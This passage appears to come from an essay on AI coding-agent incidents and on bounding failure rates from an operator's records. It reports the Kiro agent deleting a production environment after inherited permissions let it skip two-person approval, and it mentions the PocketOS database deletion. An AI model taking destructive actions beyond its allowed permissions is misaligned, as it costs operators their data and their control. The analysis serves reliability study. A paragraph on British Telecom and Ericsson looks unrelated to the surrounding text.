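A single incident can show that a type of failure is possible. The CrowdStrike outage showed that a monitor's rule update can disable millions of hosts, and the PocketOS incident showed that one valid key can delete a database and its backups. Incidents can also expose gaps in safeguards. Adversa AI cites a Financial Times report on Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that deleted and rebuilt a production environment in December 2025. Kiro normally needed approval from two people, but it had inherited an engineer's wider permissions, so the approval requirement didn't apply. Engineers restored the service from backups and templates in about 13 hours. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame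 and attributes the outage to a misconfigured role.

These incidents can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. A forum reply to the June 2025 report says they happen "quite rarely" but gives no count of deletions or sessions. Adversa AI's list covers June 2025 to July 2026 but leaves out PocketOS, one of the best-known cases of that period. Of its nine cases, three ended in full recovery, two in partial recovery and four in none. Those shares aren't reliable recovery rates because people rarely report easy recoveries, a problem that also affects the issue reports in the review of 50 agent systems.

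Success stories have the opposite bias, toward unusually good results. British Telecom's trial became famous because it went exceptionally well and because Ericsson had permission to quote it. Wiger preferred the phrase "better than 5 nines".

An operator can get a rough upper limit from its own records, provided it counts all its sessions and would notice a failure. If n similar, independent sessions pass without a particular failure, then with 95% confidence

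failure rate per session < about 3 / n

After 3,000 sessions without an incident, an operator can rule out an incident rate above one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such sessions, and the operator has to start the count again whenever the model, harness or set of permissions changes.
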